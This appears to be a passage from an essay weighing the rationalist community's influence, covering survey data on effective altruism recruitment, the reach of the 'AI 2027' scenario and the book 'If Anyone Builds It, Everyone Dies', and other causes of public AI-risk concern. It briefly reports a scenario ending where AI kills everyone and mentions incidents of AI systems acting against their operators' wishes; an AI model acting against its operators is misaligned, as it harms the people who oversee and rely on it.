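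Yudkowsky's writing ranked highly by every method. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts it in the top group, along with 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom and Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second tier because their rank depended on the method. This is still a strong result for LessWrong, since Rose thought most of the influences the survey recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes the site's worst years.

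However, no single influence received more than a tenth of the points. When respondents could name anything in their lives, about half of the answers had no clear connection to effective altruism, rationality or similar ideas. Some credited a supportive family or a naturally open mind.

Personal ties also mattered more than the LessWrong censuses suggest. Open Philanthropy found that another person played some part in introducing 79 of its 217 survey respondents (36 percent) to these ideas. The share was about ten points lower when counting only respondents for whom that person was central. That is still around twice the share of LessWrong members who credit a friend, though the two surveys asked different questions.

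The table gives fuller results from the 2023 survey, in which about 350 people could each choose four main influences. The counts are rounded to the nearest five.

| Influence | Times chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% |
| University groups | 90 | 26% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 17% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% |
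| The rest of LessWrong | 40 | 11% |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 | 4% |

Fewer than a quarter of respondents chose Yudkowsky's writing, the rest of LessWrong, or both. This doesn't fit well with Wentworth's impression that one post brought in most newcomers, although the survey covered more than alignment and probably missed many of the most recent ones.

Both surveys largely miss the people these influences put off, and Rose calls the 2020 data mostly success stories. Even these respondents reacted negatively to items connected with rationality more often than to other items. The staff also invited people they or their advisers knew, which favours influences common in their own circle.

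Lightcone used the 2023 figures in its appeal for donations to argue that it was good value. It divided each organisation's count by an estimate of its spending, which gave 6.8 choices per million dollars for itself and LessWrong and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. The difference is meaningless because the counts are so small and the budgets so uncertain. Lightcone called the calculation an abuse of numbers. It is also a poor guide to what another million dollars would achieve, because LessWrong's users write most of the site for free.

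### "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a detailed story in which an AI company automates its own research and races a Chinese rival. The reader then chooses between an ending in which the AI kills everyone and one in which the company slows down and people keep control.

The scenario's website had about 5 million users and 10 million pageviews in 2025, slightly more users than LessWrong. The two most popular videos about it had about 9 million and 4 million views. Lightcone guessed that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, but gave no method that an outsider could check. US vice president JD Vance read the scenario.

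Most visitors did not read the whole scenario. They spent about 745,000 hours on the site, an average of nine minutes per user. At 250 words a minute, a user could read about 2,200 words in that time, a small part of the text. Some people count as several users, so the average person may have stayed longer, but many must have left after the opening.

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and Lightcone all worked on the scenario, so its link to the community is unusually clear. Lightcone claimed about 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the AI Futures Project put Lightcone's share closer to 15 percent. The two groups spent about $750,000 in all, or 15 cents per user. For that money, a few people with a good story reached far more readers than the community could have by recruiting members.

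Habryka had helped promote the scenario, but he thought its timeline was too short and its happier ending absurdly optimistic. He also said it was not obvious that all the attention had done good, though he guessed that it had.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that any superhuman AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone, so governments must stop its development. One blogger saw a subway advertisement for the book the week it came out.

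No reliable sales total for the book seems to be public. It made the New York Times bestseller list, so it sold well compared with other books that week, but the list doesn't show how many buyers finished or believed it. Lightcone claimed only about 7 percent of the credit for the book's impact.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* mentions both projects in an appeal for Lightcone, along with the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report that urged the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. Lightcone built the site within a week. The report's writers then added a disclaimer saying that they had hired Lightcone because it could build a good website quickly, and that they did not endorse its philosophical views. Outsiders can evidently value the community's skills without wanting to be associated with its beliefs.

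### Did the new audience join?

No published figures show how many people went from either work to LessWrong, a meetup or a campaign. If one in a thousand users of the *AI 2027* website had become a firm member of the community, it would have gained about 5,000 people, more than the highest estimate of its firm membership in 2024. Growth that large would have been hard to miss at meetups and on LessWrong, so the true share was probably far smaller.

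Some readers may have joined something else, such as a campaign to pause AI, or told a politician that they were worried. LessWrong's census alone would miss most of these people. Researchers could check by asking new members of several groups where they first encountered the argument about AI risk, then asking a year later whether they were still involved.

### AI risk in 2026

By late 2026, governments and the heads of AI companies were arguing in public about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it. The community had been warning of the danger for two decades, but its early warnings did not necessarily cause the later concern.

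AI progress is the most obvious rival explanation, since chatbots have made much of the argument easier to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and said recent systems had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Incidents in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes can also persuade people who have never heard of Yudkowsky.

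Professors also have an authority that bloggers lack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the competition to build AGI as "a race towards the edge of a cliff", according to Fortune (2025). He pointed out that even the chief executives in the race had said the winner might well cause human extinction. His warning relied partly on these company leaders, some of whom had taken the idea seriously after encountering it through Yudkowsky or Bostrom. This makes the academic and rationalist routes to influence hard to separate.

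Funding also connects them. Open Philanthropy claims that its early support for AI safety helped make people aware of the risks, and names the Center for AI Safety among the groups it funded. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Altman and Hassabis signed it. A newspaper reader would have seen a warning from scientists and executives, with no sign that rationalist forums had discussed the same danger for years.

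Similar language can also give a false impression of influence. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, was struck in China by how closely Chinese officials' and researchers' categories of risk matched those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He said he did not know how much of this came from those forums. Chinese and Western experts had already been meeting privately, and people who study the same technology may arrive at similar lists independently.

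The case for the community's influence is therefore strongest for the years before about 2016, when it helped a few founders and donors take AGI seriously and had little competition. Kokotajlo thought its later contributions were still large, but made up a smaller share of a much larger total. He also worried that presidents and legislators might listen to warnings from professors such as Hinton but dismiss the same warnings from "nerdy weirdos". In that case, he wrote, the harm from the community's prominence might outweigh all the good it had done.
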